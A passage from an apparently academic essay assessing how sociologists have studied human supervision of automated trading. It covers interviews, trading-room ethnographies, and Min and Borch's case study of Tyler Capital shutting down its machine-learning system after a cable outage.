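The third gap Duterme identifies concerns what people perceive without language. He draws on the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce, who divided signs into three types. A drawing of a fox resembles the fox, a paw print in the snow is a trace the fox left, and the word "fox" refers to the animal only by convention. Duterme argues that interviews capture only the conventional kind, while a trader's surroundings are full of changing numbers, flashing coloured arrows and alarms.

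Duterme applies this to stock market indices. A trader may read a movement in an index as a picture of the whole market's mood, or as a trace of one trader, such as a spoofer, who misleads others by placing orders without intending to trade. Or the trader may react to a round number because other traders do. He thinks only someone who observes the decision as it happens can tell which of these explains it.

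This seems the weakest part of his case. An observer can see a trader look up at an arrow, but must still rely on the trader's words to learn what the arrow meant to him or her. Still, the point matters for supervision, because people whose job is to notice that something is wrong may respond to the look of a screen or a change in the noise of a room. The hedge fund manager learned of the flash crash from shouting. If a firm moved its supervisors to a quiet room or let them work from home, they might lose a warning that the firm had never listed among its controls.

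### Is talk poor evidence of conduct?

Duterme's examples fit the broader complaint by Jerolmack and Khan that researchers too readily infer what people do from what they say. The sociologists Michèle Lamont and Ann Swidler replied the same year, 2014, in *Methodological Pluralism and the Possibilities and Limits of Interviewing*. They considered the match between attitudes and behaviour too narrow a test, and proposed asking what each method is best for. They thought interviews were good at showing how people classify the world and rank one another within it. The word "anti-trader", for example, shows that a firm has come to see the job as the opposite of trading, however well its traders do it.

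Lamont and Swidler make the stronger argument about sociology in general. But whether people would stop a malfunctioning algorithm is a question about behaviour, so Jerolmack and Khan's warning that people may not do what they say still applies.

Even so, some interview statements are better evidence of conduct than others. The clearing bank's head of risk said what he *would* do if a client's trading looked abnormal. This was probably a sincere plan, but the quoted passage does not mention a call he had actually made. The developer at the British hedge fund described something that had happened. The developer had also been on the losing side and thought the decision a shame, and so had little reason to flatter the managers by inventing their caution. The refusal is therefore fairly credible. The claim that the rejected model was the best the team had ever had is less credible, because people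 tend to think well of their own rejected work.

### Checking one account against another

MacKenzie deals with unreliable interviewees by triangulation, checking one source against another of a different kind or with different interests. If two rivals give conflicting versions of an event, a third person with no stake in the rivalry may be able to settle it. Duterme accepts that this works but considers conflict between rivals the easiest bias to deal with. When everyone has the same reason to keep quiet, their accounts don't conflict. Ten Belgian currency traders from ten banks could all have said that trading on the bank's own account was over, and their agreement would have looked like confirmation.

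That is a fair criticism of checking traders against traders, but MacKenzie also compared what high-frequency traders said about their signals with what he heard from suppliers of the communication links that carry them. He read economists' studies of market data too, which confirm that movements in futures prices help to predict share prices and that high-frequency firms trade as if they use this. Traders could not have hidden that pattern by agreeing to keep quiet.

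Human oversight leaves few traces in market data, and a supplier knows which cable it installed but not who is on duty. MacKenzie's remedy, which draws on both sources, therefore works better for studying signals, his own subject, than for studying supervision.

Sometimes an interviewer cannot tell whether people don't know something or don't want to disclose it. In the early 2000s, a Chicago firm joined sections of existing fibre-optic cable to make the fastest route to New Jersey, which traders called the gold line. One of MacKenzie's interviewees said that it roughly followed Interstate 80. Others who had worked for the firm at the time either did not know the route or were reluctant to disclose it. Similarly, if an engineer doesn't say who is allowed to raise a trading limit, the interviewer may not be able to tell whether the engineer knows.

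People speak more freely about other firms' failings. The manager of a trading venue told Beunza and colleagues that he had called the venue's members about a data problem, and that one member was glad of the call because somebody there had accidentally turned off an automatic protection across all its markets. The member might not have volunteered this to a sociologist. A fund manager recalled asking another fund's head of trading about slippage, the difference between the expected and actual cost of a trade, and finding that she had no idea how large hers was. Such stories are second-hand and the teller may exaggerate, but they can reveal failings that people don't discuss at their own firms.

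### "We always have someone watching"

Suppose the head of trading at a proprietary firm says in an interview that somebody always monitors trading in real time. This is decent evidence that the firm has a policy of real-time monitoring and that its managers think the policy worth mentioning, but weak evidence that somebody is in fact always watching.

A head of trading who admitted to a gap in monitoring would be admitting to a breach of EU rules. Every competitor under those rules has the same reason not to admit one, so if nine other heads of trading also say that someone is always monitoring, their answers add much less than nine independent pieces of evidence. A head of trading may also be honest but wrong, and not count the ten minutes when the only person on the evening shift fetches dinner, because everybody has done that for years without incident.

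The word "someone" also leaves out whether that person can recognize a problem and act on it. At a firm that divides its knowledge as the market maker does, the person on duty may be unable to tell a fault from a strategy. If the algorithm has learned its own rules, its developers may not be able to tell either. The person on duty may also lack the authority to stop a profitable algorithm, or be afraid to use it. "Watching" requires being able to see what the algorithm is doing. Min and Borch report that when Tyler Capital lost its usual monitoring connection, staff took almost 30 minutes to activate the kill switch.

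An aside may tell a researcher more than the official answer. In his account of the flash crash, the hedge fund manager mentioned that the friends he would normally have called were probably not at their desks, because it was evening. He was talking about whom to call for news, so he had no reason to make anyone's monitoring look better or worse. The remark suggests asking who watches the algorithms in the evening, though it doesn't prove that anyone had left one unattended. The friends may not have been trading at that hour, or may have had colleagues on a late shift.

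Interviewers would learn more from specific questions. They could ask who was on duty at seven o'clock last Thursday and what else that person was doing, what the last alert was and who responded, and when somebody last stopped an algorithm and how long after the first sign of trouble. People can lie in reply to these questions too, but lying about last Thursday is riskier than falsely answering "always", because someone may be able to check the answer against the firm's rota and system logs.

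A researcher who can't get the logs could interview risk staff at clearing banks and support staff at exchanges, who call trading firms when something looks wrong. They would know how long it usually takes to reach a person who understands the problem, and they have less reason than the firm to make the answer sound good. But they would know only about the times they noticed something and called.

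## What researchers saw inside trading rooms

A researcher who spends a day in a trading room can see who is on duty, how often that person checks the screens and what happens when they step away. Few researchers have had this access, and most of those who did observed people who still made the trades themselves.

### The early observers

*Tools of the Trade* (2004) is based on sixty half-day visits that Beunza and Stark made over more than two years to the New York trading room of an international investment bank. They watched three of the room's ten trading desks in detail and had their own desk, computer and telephone there for the final year. The traders practised arbitrage, profiting from price differences between related securities. They relied heavily on computers but mostly decided for themselves what to buy and sell.

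The anthropologist Caitlin Zaloom started as a runner in Chicago and then became a trader in treasury bond futures in London, so she saw the work firsthand. But Harrington (2008), reviewing her book *Out of the Pits*, complained that it contained virtually no information about method. After several close readings, Harrington was fairly sure that the Chicago fieldwork began in the summer of 1998 and the London fieldwork in the autumn of 2000, but could not work out when the fieldwork ended.

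Nelms (2016) reports in *Olivier Godechot* that Godechot worked at the trading desk of a Paris brokerage in the late 1990s. Marc Lenglet held regulatory posts in banking and finance before he became an academic, according to his NEOMA Business School profile, which also lists a 2011 article on how algorithmic trading was reshaping regulation. In a later study, summarised by Lange and colleagues, he and a co-author followed an algorithm that a brokerage used to handle its clients' orders. Compliance is a good place to study controls, but a broker that passes on clients' orders is a different business from a proprietary trading firm.

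These observers watched very little fully automated trading. The clearest exception was in a corner of the bank Beunza and Stark studied, where four "robots", as the traders called them, bought and sold shares by themselves. A trader called Tom looked after one of them. On one of his screens, a slash sign moved as long as prices kept arriving. If it stopped, he knew the robot might be using old prices, which could show opportunities that did not exist. Five coloured squares showed how quickly his orders were getting through. He also listened to the room, and told the researchers that when he heard "screams of agony" from nearby desks, he might switch the robot off even if the squares were green.

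Tom supervised an algorithm for a living, and he described the work in the trading room where he did it. An interviewer who met him elsewhere would probably have missed the slash sign. But Beunza and Stark quote what Tom said he did when he heard screams and do not describe seeing him do it, so even here the evidence that a person stops the machine is a trader's own account.

### Five high-frequency firms

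Lange (2016), in *Organizational Ignorance*, studied trading that was much closer to full automation. She visited five proprietary HFT firms for stays of a few hours to six weeks and recorded what she saw in research diaries. She also drew on 82 interviews with high-frequency traders and people who serve the industry, including compliance officers, lawyers and technology suppliers. She does not break the visits down by firm, so readers cannot tell whether she knew all five reasonably well or one well and four slightly.

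The first firm occupied a dusty loft near Wall Street. A trader told the researcher she would have to wait because the man she had come to see was busy coding for him. She found the room calm and quiet, and at first it looked relaxed and collaborative. Once she started asking questions, she had trouble working out what anybody was doing.

The traders would not let Lange watch freely. At least at first, she could not sit with them during the busiest hours, usually before noon, or see the displays that showed their algorithms running. Most of the traders she visited had put filters on their screens so that only a person directly in front could read the code, and some had walls between their desks. They hardly spoke to each other about the market, and no sounds marked winning or losing trades. Lange decided that the best method was to interview traders at their desks while they traded, so she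 was again relying on what people said.

Her presence was still useful, most clearly when a team let her sit in on a job interview. The traders sat in a circle around the candidate, a programmer. After some questions about his background, they asked whom he was coding for, what order types that firm used and how long it held its positions. He answered some of these questions. When they asked about a non-disclosure agreement, he said he thought he had received one as a PDF, but it was two years old and had probably expired. The head of algorithmic trading added that it was unenforceable anyway.

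Lange saw a trading firm use job interviews to learn competitors' secrets. A trader probably wouldn't volunteer this to a sociologist, and the head of algorithmic trading discussed it in an interview after she had already seen it happen. Her account is very strong evidence that at least one firm did this. She describes nothing comparable about human oversight, such as a trader overriding a limit or stopping an algorithm.

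### "That I don't know"

Lange had signed a confidentiality agreement by the time she sat beside traders and asked what their systems were doing. They often replied, "That I don't know." At first she suspected they knew but were not allowed to tell her, or did not want to.

A lawyer who advised HFT firms on protecting their secrets offered a different explanation. In what he called the vertical model, the trader who thinks up a strategy tells the developers only what they need to know, and each developer writes a fragment without seeing the whole. In the horizontal model, the whole team knows the full strategy, so any member could leave with it. Lange reports that the fastest firms mostly prefer the vertical model because their code is short and simple, and a rival could easily use it. One trader compared working this way to doing a jigsaw puzzle without the picture, and admitted that it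 had drawbacks.

Other evidence supports the lawyer. When Lange went back to the traders, one told her he knew in theory what should be inside the system but not how to code it. A partner at a company that ran technology for such firms said in some cases even the head of trading did not know what an algorithm was doing. The electronic market maker that Beunza and colleagues interviewed in 2011 also divided up its knowledge. It is safe to conclude that some trading firms deliberately keep their own staff ignorant.

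That does not establish that any particular trader was telling Lange the truth. The lawyer was describing how firms are organised, not what the man at the next desk knew. In a firm where many people really are ignorant, a trader who does know can give the same answer and be believed. Lange also notes a reason to prefer ignorance, which is that nobody can hold people accountable for something they don't know. (One of her informants thought the opposite, that the vertical model makes it easier to assign blame, because managers know who wrote which part of the code and when.)

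One episode suggests that at least some of the silence was concealment. Towards the end of a long visit, Lange asked a trader whether she could watch him work. He agreed, but wanted to turn off the screen with his code first. She told him not to worry, since she could not read it. He said he knew that, but did not want anyone to see him showing it to her. Later, she met him in the trading room after everyone else had gone home. He was no longer worried about the code and explained in great detail how he had built the system that executed his trades.

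During working hours, then, she would have recorded that the trader would not show his code. In the evening, when the audience was different, she recorded that he understood his system very well. A researcher who left at five every day could easily have concluded that he did not understand it.

If a trader really doesn't know, supervision would be weaker, as it might be at the market maker. But if the trader knows and won't say, the firm may be supervising its algorithms competently, and the researcher has learned only that it is discreet. A researcher could sometimes find out which is true by waiting until the system misbehaves and seeing whether the trader fixes it or has to call someone. This requires a long stay and a seat at the desk during the busiest hours.

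But traders can notice that they are losing money without understanding all of the code. Lange writes that a separate risk and capital team keeps orders within price limits, catches typing errors and sets the losses at which a system should stop trading. Most of this work doesn't require knowing the strategy. This team is the most interesting group for a study of oversight, but Lange mentions it only in passing, relying on the lawyer's account of how firms are organised, and doesn't describe spending a day with it.

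### One story from several firms

Lange put her account together from many settings and interviews to protect the people who had talked to her. She says that the story does not represent any single firm and that she does not aim to generalise across the five.

This protection limits what readers can learn, as the case of the trader who stayed late shows. He had built his own system and could explain it. This would be normal if he worked at a firm with the horizontal model. But he may have worked at a vertical firm, in which case its employees were less separated from each other's work than the lawyer believed. The second possibility would count against one of the article's main ideas, but only Lange can tell which is right.

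Merging also makes it harder to trace causes. In an invented example, traders at one firm cannot explain their algorithms, and traders at another are slow to stop an algorithm that has gone wrong. If the two firms were merged into one account, the first fact would look like the cause of the second. A claim that one led to the other requires both to have happened at the same firm. Merging is less of a problem for claims that a practice exists, because a practice Lange saw at any of the five firms exists regardless of which firm it was.

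Readers also cannot derive numbers from the account. "Most" of the traders she visited had screen filters, but if she spent six weeks at one firm and an afternoon at another, "most" could mean most of the people in one room.

Lange could have called the firms A to E and kept their stories apart. That would have helped readers, but anyone who had worked at a firm in a dusty loft near Wall Street and remembered a sociologist staying for weeks could have looked up what Firm B's traders said about their boss. Her choice is defensible, but it limits what others can do with her evidence. A study of a named firm, such as Tyler Capital, does not have this problem.

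She wanted to understand how traders describe themselves and make sense of their secrecy, which is a different question from how well firms supervise their algorithms. She took her approach from a study of scientists in which the researchers refused to treat the scientists' stories as reliable reports of how discoveries came about. Citing her article as a factual survey of what high-frequency traders know would ignore her caution about their statements.

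### Four weeks with options traders

Private equity firms had turned Souleles away, but he later got a seat in a trading room. *Why would you buy an electric car on Jetski Friday?* (Souleles 2021) draws on two weeks in February and two in May 2019 at an American proprietary trading firm that he calls TradeCo. He sat with seven men who made markets in options, which are contracts that give their owner the right to buy or sell a share at a set price by a set date. He stayed nine to ten hours a day and tried to type everything anyone said, as well as who came and went, what they ate and what was on television. He ended up with about 1,000 pages of notes.

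The traders talked almost without pause. In one exchange of less than thirty seconds, they remarked that Apple's shares had become more volatile, regretted a trade, wondered whether the market was about to fall and cheered when a car came up as a prize on a game show. They priced options on 40 to 60 companies, and much of the job was arguing about them.

The article describes one such argument, about Tesla. Jeff Miller, the head of the group, was tired of betting against a company whose share price seemed unaffected by bad news. The supervising partner of the office stopped by, asked about Tesla and said he was thinking of buying options that would pay off if the shares fell. A trader told Jeff that the group would do whatever he said. Jeff objected that it was not just his trade, asked for a vote and said he did not want the decision shifted onto him. The group gradually moved towards a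 bet timed for the day Tesla had to repay a large debt.

TradeCo's team discusses its positions, but at least two of the traders said they didn't care, and the man in charge was trying to avoid being the only one to blame. An interviewer who asked how the firm decides on its positions would probably have heard only that the team discusses them. A decision that seven people have nominally approved may have received real attention from only one or two of them.

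Souleles's notes are a good record but not a verbatim one, because people sometimes talked faster than he could type. At one point in the Tesla argument, he recorded only that there was a long discussion about whether to trade it. For publication, he cut and condensed some remarks and turned fragments into sentences. He also did not see how the bet turned out, because the debt fell due on 1 March, after his first visit had ended. He infers from the later fall in the share price that the group likely made money. To judge whether the team's way of deciding works, a reader would need its trading records.

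Souleles probably got so much more than Lange did because of the nature of the work. TradeCo's traders did not depend on reaching the exchange a millionth of a second before their rivals, and a rival who overheard them complaining about Tesla would not have learned how to price options. Much of what they knew lay in judgement and long experience of working together, which a visitor could not copy. They also did much of their thinking aloud. At a firm where people sit silently behind filtered screens, a researcher with full permission to record every word would have little to write down.

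For the same reason, his study is a poor guide to fully automated firms. The TradeCo traders used a program they called "the scanner", which searched for promising trades and appeared in a small window on their monitors. But they argued among themselves about what an option was worth and how much to bet. In an HFT firm, people settle such questions weeks earlier, when they write the code and set its limits, so there may be no conversation like the one in the Tesla scene when the trade happens.

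Souleles describes automation from the outside. The traders often could not tell who was on the other side of their trades, or why a politician's remark moved index futures, and then the shares of individual companies, so fast. They joked about "Jetski Fridays", when a few soothing words from an official would lift the whole market and let Americans with retirement accounts buy a jet ski. This is good evidence of how automated markets feel to people who work beside them, but much weaker evidence of how those markets work.

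### What an observer misses

Even an observer with full access to a trading room sees only what happens there. A high-frequency firm's algorithms run on distant servers, and they have already made their decisions by the time a number changes on the trader's screen. The observer can study supervision by watching how the trader reacts to the number. But if the trader does nothing, the observer cannot tell from the room whether there was anything to react to.

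Reading the code would explain only part of an algorithm's behavior, because the code determines how the algorithm responds to a given input but not which inputs it will get. Those depend on what everyone else's algorithms are doing. Lange long assumed that learning to read the code would let her understand the whole picture, and she later came to see this as a belief she had picked up from the traders. In *On studying algorithms ethnographically*, Lange, Lenglet and Seyfert call financial algorithms "objects of ignorance" and argue that they jeopardize ethnography's traditional categories and methods. That seems right for the algorithms themselves, but an ethnographer can still study the people around them in much the usual way if the firm allows it.

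A more promising remedy is to combine the observer's notes with the firm's logs. If the notes say that a trader swore and called the risk desk at 10:42, and the log shows that somebody raised a position limit at 10:44, a researcher needs both records to see that the call may have led to the change. Neither Lange nor Souleles reports having had such logs.

People may also behave differently because a stranger is watching. Souleles writes that, as near as he could tell, the TradeCo team did not act or trade any differently while he was there. They mostly ignored him. A few times they joked that he might secretly be a regulator, and now and then they made sure he wrote something down.

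His judgement is plausible. Seven people would find it tiring to perform for ten hours a day over four weeks with their own firm's money at stake, and a team anxious to impress would not have put on a game show. Even with a researcher sitting next to him, Duterme's currency trader kept placing trades of a kind his bank was supposed to have given up. But Souleles had never seen the team without himself in the room, so he could not compare how they behaved when he was absent. The jokes about a regulator also show that the traders had at least thought about who might read his notes.

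A visitor's presence is most likely to change small habits that take little effort to change. Traders won't give up a profitable trade because an anthropologist is watching, but one who normally dismisses a warning without reading it might read it if a researcher is taking notes nearby. This is a problem for studies of oversight, because whether traders read warnings is what the researcher wants to find out. The bias probably makes supervision look more careful than it is, so a lapse in front of a visitor is stronger evidence of how traders normally work than an hour of visible diligence.

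A researcher can also become part of a firm's politics. At the end of Lange's stay in New York, the chief executive of one of the firms she studied invited her to his home. During the interview he asked her to turn off the recorder, and then asked what she had learned from his traders, because they would never reveal their intentions to him. Lange felt she had become a spy. She wondered how much she could tell him, and what would happen if the traders found out. Any traders who had expected such a conversation would have had a good reason to answer her questions with "That I don't know", even when they knew the answer.

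With this request, the firm's chief executive was asking a sociologist what his own traders were trying to do. He may have been testing her, or just curious. But if he was serious, at least one person at the top of a high-frequency firm felt he could not see what the people under him intended.

### The odds of being there

The events that matter most for oversight are rare, so a visitor may simply not be there when they happen. The following numbers are an illustration and do not come from any firm. Suppose that a firm has an average of four serious incidents in 250 trading days, roughly a year, and that they strike at random. Each day then has a 1.6% chance of an incident and a 98.4% chance of passing quietly. The chance that *n* days in a row all pass quietly is 0.984 multiplied by itself *n* times, and the chance of seeing at least one incident is whatever remains:

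1 − 0.984ⁿ

The chance of seeing an incident is about 9% for a researcher who visits for six days, 28% for twenty days (the length of Souleles's stay), and 38% for thirty days (about as long as Lange's longest visit). Beunza and Stark's sixty half-days also give 38%, if incidents are as likely in the morning as in the afternoon. A researcher would need 43 days for a 50% chance and 143 days, well over half a year of full-time attendance, for a 90% chance.

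The real chance of seeing an incident is probably lower. If half of all incidents happen in the busy hours before noon and the firm keeps the visitor out until noon, the chance over thirty days falls from 38% to 21%. Incidents may also cluster, since a turbulent week can cause several, in which case a visitor who arrives in a quiet month is likely to see none. A firm may be more willing to receive guests in a quiet month. If the firm has only one serious incident a year, the chance over thirty days is about 11%.

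A researcher also has to see at least two incidents to tell whether staff respond the same way each time. With four incidents a year, the chance of seeing two or more in thirty days is about 8%. A single incident can still be very valuable for a claim about mechanism, because the researcher can follow who noticed what, who called whom and how long it took.

The same arithmetic applies when a researcher sees nothing go wrong. Suppose a reader initially thinks a firm is equally likely to have four serious incidents a year or none. If a researcher spends thirty trading days there, or six weeks, without seeing an incident, the reader should raise the probability of none from 50% to about 62%. That is a small change for a visit that may have taken years of letters and introductions to arrange.

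Researchers could rely less on luck by asking a firm to call them in whenever something goes wrong. They could then sit in on the discussion while people still disagree about what happened and have the logs in front of them. In a year with four incidents, they could observe all four discussions and spend perhaps a week in total. But the firm would have to agree to admit an outsider when things had gone badly.

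## Tyler Capital, a firm that opened its doors

Tyler Capital, a London firm, has come close to this arrangement. It did not call researchers in during an incident, but it later gave them its incident reports and let them question its staff and print its name. Min and Borch's article about the firm is the most detailed account so far of people supervising a machine-learning system that trades.

Tyler Capital is a proprietary trading firm founded in 2003. At the time of the study it had about 50 employees and mostly traded futures (contracts to buy or sell something at a set price on a later date) at high speed on the Chicago Mercantile Exchange. A machine-learning system, not the firm's traders, devised the strategies and traded on them. Staff tried to keep bad data out of the system and stop it from manipulating the market, and would shut it down if necessary.

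### What the researchers had to go on

From November 2017, Min and Borch held 23 interviews with 18 people at the firm, more than a third of its staff. They talked to the founder, the managers and people from every team and level, and spent most of a day away from the office with the chief technology officer. The interview transcripts fill 429 pages. Only about five of the interviews were repeats, and some of those were with the chief executive and the chief technology officer, who had led the firm's turn to machine learning. The researchers therefore probably know the leaders' view best.

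They also visited the firm three times over a year and a half, for a couple of days each time. The firm gave them access cards and let them see every part of the organisation. Employees explained their tools, and the researchers sat in on management meetings. They had more access than Lange, whom traders kept away from their screens during the busiest hours. But the visits totalled only about six days, so the researchers had little chance of seeing a serious incident, and they do not report one.

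Confidential documents made up for some of this. Management handed over 324 pages, including incident reports and protocols for future incidents. A report that staff wrote at the time is usually a better guide to the order of events than anyone's memory. But it is still the firm's own account, and staff may have written it with a regulator in mind.

### Both cables at once

The staff worked in London, but the trading system ran on a server in the CME's data centre in Aurora, Illinois. To watch it, the firm relied on a network provider with two high-speed cables under the Atlantic. The provider had placed the cables far apart so that one accident would not cut both, but in February 2017 a ship dragging its anchor did.

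The system in Aurora kept trading because it did not need London, but the firm lost its fast view of the orders the system was placing. Staff received an automatic alert, and the head of trading took charge under a procedure the firm had written in advance. He worked with the firm's engineers, the network provider and the CME to find the cause and judge the effect on the business. He also turned on a manual monitoring tool the CME provided, but it was slightly slower than the lost connection, and he decided it was not good enough. He then used the kill switch, and the firm withdrew from the market.

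The connection came back about twelve hours later. Staff checked the system, reconciled all the orders with particular care and kept a backup network running for another twelve hours. Afterwards they met to go over the cause, the effect on the business and their own response.

Min and Borch describe the timing in two ways. When they tell the story, they say the firm completed the whole process within 30 minutes of learning about the outage, which seems quick. Later they write that staff took almost 30 minutes to activate the kill switch, and concede that this is not fast. Both descriptions can be true, but neither divides the half hour into stages, so readers cannot tell when the manual tool started working. This matters because having a slightly delayed view of the orders for half an hour is a much smaller lapse than having no view.

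They also leave out what the system traded during that time, whether it made or lost money, and how the command to stop reached Illinois with both cables cut. The kill switch worked, so there must have been another route. A firm without such a route could lose its kill switch and its monitoring at the same moment, and an account of how Tyler Capital avoided this would have been useful to other firms.

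No researcher was there that day, and the interviews at Tyler Capital began nine months later, so the story is reconstructed from records and memory. Min and Borch tried to track what each relevant person did during an incident, because no single employee could describe the whole response. That protects the account against one person's vanity or poor memory, but less against a version that colleagues agreed on when they reviewed the incident, months before any sociologist asked about it. The network provider and the CME were also involved and had less reason to flatter Tyler Capital, but Min and Borch do not report asking either about it.

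Min and Borch use the shutdown to illustrate how a firm might meet the EU's requirement for proper monitoring, but Tyler Capital stopped trading almost a year before the legislation they cite took effect in 2018. The firm may have been preparing for the new rules, and older rules may have required something similar. Still, a firm that halts before the law requires it to is probably more cautious than one that halts to comply.

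### Reading the incident through a theory

Min and Borch interpret the episode using research on "high-reliability organisations", such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control, which do dangerous work with few accidents. Scholars in that field attribute this safety record to five habits: looking for small failures, distrusting simple explanations, paying close attention to day-to-day operations, preparing to recover from trouble, and letting whoever knows most make the decisions, regardless of rank.

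Min and Borch find all five habits in the cable incident, and the first four fit reasonably well. As evidence of the fifth, they note that the head of trading led the response instead of the machine-learning experts. But he was also a senior manager, and the written procedure put him in charge, so a firm that deferred to rank would have done the same.

Tyler Capital's managers and staff were also explicitly committed to these principles. If they already described their work in the theory's terms, some of the match between the theory and the firm may come from shared vocabulary. The kill switch is better evidence, because using it meant giving up trading while the system was working normally.

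The case adds something to that research because Tyler Capital stopped despite having competitors and owners who wanted a profit. Most of the organisations the researchers admire are public bodies, which rarely face competitors.

### A disaster to order

In the autumn of 2018, Tyler Capital hired an American law firm specialising in financial regulation and litigation to run a simulated enforcement exercise. The trading system first went through an imaginary market disaster. The company then faced mock litigation, with the kind of searching questions that regulators ask after a real disaster.

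In the scenario, a combination of failures caused the system's strategies to interact badly and build up large, aggressive positions. These positions set off a market panic and exposed the firm to massive risk while its usual monitoring was faulty. The company had to relax some of its controls to make the scenario possible. A senior software engineer told Min and Borch that the system had to do things "it's not actually allowed to do".

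The law firm concluded that the protections around the system were "extremely strong", but the company still used the exercise to formalise and strengthen some of its monitoring procedures.

The verdict that the disaster could not happen with the controls in place is only partly reassuring, because the company and its lawyers had thought of the disaster themselves. Unlikely events can defeat sensible precautions, as happened with the ship in the Atlantic the year before. The company was also paying the lawyers who gave the verdict, and their written opinion that its controls were strong could help it if a real regulator made inquiries. The changes to the monitoring procedures are more persuasive, since they imply that the company had found something to improve.

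Min and Borch had been interviewing staff for almost a year by then, but they do not describe attending the exercise. They rely on internal documents and what employees told them. They also do not report how long staff took to stop the simulated system, the obvious figure to compare with the half hour in 2017.

The questions in the mock litigation point to a different difficulty. A person can stop a machine-learning system without understanding it, but will struggle to explain its trades to a regulator. In *Toward a Sociology of Machine Learning Explainability*, Borch and Min (2022) studied how one trading firm tried to explain the predictions of a deep neural network, a type of machine-learning model whose reasoning is very hard for people to follow. They found that the effort involved treating the machine as somewhat human and people as somewhat machine-like, and call the result "human–machine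 companionship". Their abstract does not name the firm. Tyler Capital is an obvious candidate, since the same two researchers knew it so well, but their article about it describes its system only as machine learning. Unless someone confirms that the firms are different, the two articles may not be evidence from two firms.

### Reasons to believe the firm

Min and Borch saw that their informants had an interest in looking reliable, which might make the account too rosy. So they compared what people said across teams and ranks, and checked the interviews against documents and their own observations. They became convinced that the firm meant what it said about reliability.

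The researchers give other reasons to trust their account. Management met every request for further data, and staff shared detailed information about incidents, which a firm interested only in its image might have withheld. The researchers say they felt no pressure, open or tacit, to flatter the firm, and the European Research Council funded their work.

These are good reasons, and few studies of trading firms can offer as many. They support the claim that Tyler Capital did not stage its caution for visitors. They are less useful for finding out what the firm left out, because researchers can request only documents that they know or suspect exist. The incident that Min and Borch describe most fully was also easy for the firm to share. A ship caused it, the staff followed their procedure, and the firm was more careful than it needed to be. A report that an engineer had ignored an alert for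 an hour would have been stronger evidence of candour.

Min and Borch also consider why the firm waived anonymity. Its managers and staff saw themselves as leaders in risk management and hoped to set the industry standard. A scholarly article that named the firm and described its procedures could help with that. The researchers admit that naming a firm can make criticism less comfortable. In their acknowledgements, they are "immensely grateful" to their informants, especially the two executives, which is ordinary courtesy but also shows that they were indebted to the people they studied.

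The firm had sought attention before the sociologists arrived. In *Prop Shop Culture*, a WatersTechnology profile from about 2016, chief technology officer Chris Donnan showed a trade journalist round an office with a roof terrace and a small putting course. He said the firm had an almost extreme "no jerks" rule and wanted to become a dominant force in trading driven by machine learning. The article links the firm's culture to its ability to attract the right people. A company with no clients to impress can still gain from being known as a well-run place to work if it competes with banks and hedge funds for engineers.

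Donnan also told WatersTechnology that the firm organised its work across teams and avoided the silos he saw at other proprietary firms. This may help explain why it could be so open. In the firms Lange described, managers gave each developer only a fragment of the strategy, so a sociologist who interviewed every team might have learned more than the staff knew. Tyler Capital had less to fear from such a visitor, so findings from it may not apply to firms that divide up knowledge in this way.

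### How much one careful firm can prove

At Tyler Capital, whose strategies came from a machine-learning system, a person had the authority to stop that system merely because he could no longer watch it closely enough, and he used that authority. The case shows that commercial pressure does not make such oversight impossible.

The case is also fairly good evidence of how this happened, apart from the gaps in timing already mentioned, but it is weak evidence of whether stopping was worthwhile. Nothing was wrong with the trading system, so the shutdown prevented no loss that anyone could see, and the firm lost whatever it would have earned before returning to the market. The head of trading may still have been right to stop, given the uncertainty at the time. Min and Borch also warn that caution by individual firms can harm the market if many withdraw at once, as happened in the flash crash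 of 2010.

The case cannot show how trading firms usually behave, since Min and Borch judge that Tyler Capital had probably gone further than most in putting these principles into practice. The incident was also unusual by their account, because firms routinely use the kill switch after excessive losses, whereas Tyler Capital used it when it had lost only some of its ability to monitor.

They do argue that the case has wider relevance. Owners of small proprietary firms often have their own money at stake, which gives them a reason to watch closely and build dependable software. All algorithmic trading firms also operate in the same closely connected markets. The second point supports the claim that other firms face the same danger, since any firm that watches a distant server can lose its connection, but it doesn't show that they would respond in the same way. Having their own money at stake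 also gives owners a reason not to halt a profitable system, because halting it costs them money.

An invented example shows how much the firm's willingness to take part weakens the evidence. Suppose that a careful firm is twenty times as likely as an ordinary one to let researchers in. If only 10% of firms are careful, the chance that a firm which opens its doors is a careful one is

(0.1 × 20) / (0.1 × 20 + 0.9 × 1) ≈ 69%

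If half of all firms are careful, a firm that lets researchers in has about a 95% chance of being careful. Researchers will therefore probably find a careful firm in either case. If a reader starts out thinking the two cases equally likely, reading about one careful volunteer should raise their probability that half of firms are careful only from 50% to 58%. If the researchers had instead picked a firm at random and required it to take part, finding it careful would raise that probability to 83%.

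By the same arithmetic, bad news about a firm that volunteered to be studied is much more informative than good news. If the firm that let researchers in had been careless, the reader should have been 87% confident that only one firm in ten is careful. So the half hour, the least flattering fact about Tyler Capital, may deserve more attention than the firm's good procedures.

Min and Borch compare that half hour with the 45 minutes in which a faulty algorithm cost the American trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million. At that average rate, a firm would lose about $300 million in half an hour. A firm this careful needed half an hour, but other firms would not necessarily need longer.

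That conclusion is premature. A less careful firm might have decided the slower tool was good enough and kept trading, leaving no response time to measure. If Tyler Capital's system had been losing a million dollars a minute, the head of trading would have had much less to consider. Min and Borch expect most firms would respond much faster to a critical failure, which is plausible, but they give no timed example.

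The half hour is better understood as the time careful people took to make a difficult judgement when nothing was visibly wrong. They had to find out what had happened, try the alternative and decide whether it was good enough. Such a delay is still a problem for anyone who relies on a person to stop an algorithm before it does damage, because a serious fault may also look minor at first. Min and Borch conclude that firms would probably need fast automatic responses as well as fast human ones.

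### The firm since the study

Tyler Capital let the researchers name it, so other people can compare their account with public sources, and a few details are unclear. Min and Borch write that the firm had traded exclusively with machine learning since 2014. But Donnan joined only in September of that year, and about two years later a WatersTechnology profile reported that the entirely machine-learning strategy had been in operation for "over a year". The firm may have decided on the strategy in 2014 and needed longer to carry it out. The profile also gives a headcount of 75 in London and Singapore, so the firm seems to have shrunk by about a third before or during the study.

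The leadership has also changed. According to *TYLER CAPITAL LIMITED*, the firm's entry in Britain's Companies House register, the chief executive, Michael Bushore, joined the board in November 2017, the month the interviews began. He left it on 31 March 2022, about six months after the article appeared online, and another director, Paul Tyler, left four weeks later. The entry still lists the founder, James Tyler, and three others as directors, but it does not show how many people the firm employs or whether it still trades.

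In an undated job advertisement, *software engineer*, Tyler Capital describes itself as a small team that uses "a combination of machine learning and algorithmic trading strategies". If the advertisement is more recent than the study, the firm may no longer rely on machine learning alone. If it is older, it may just describe the firm before it switched to machine learning alone.

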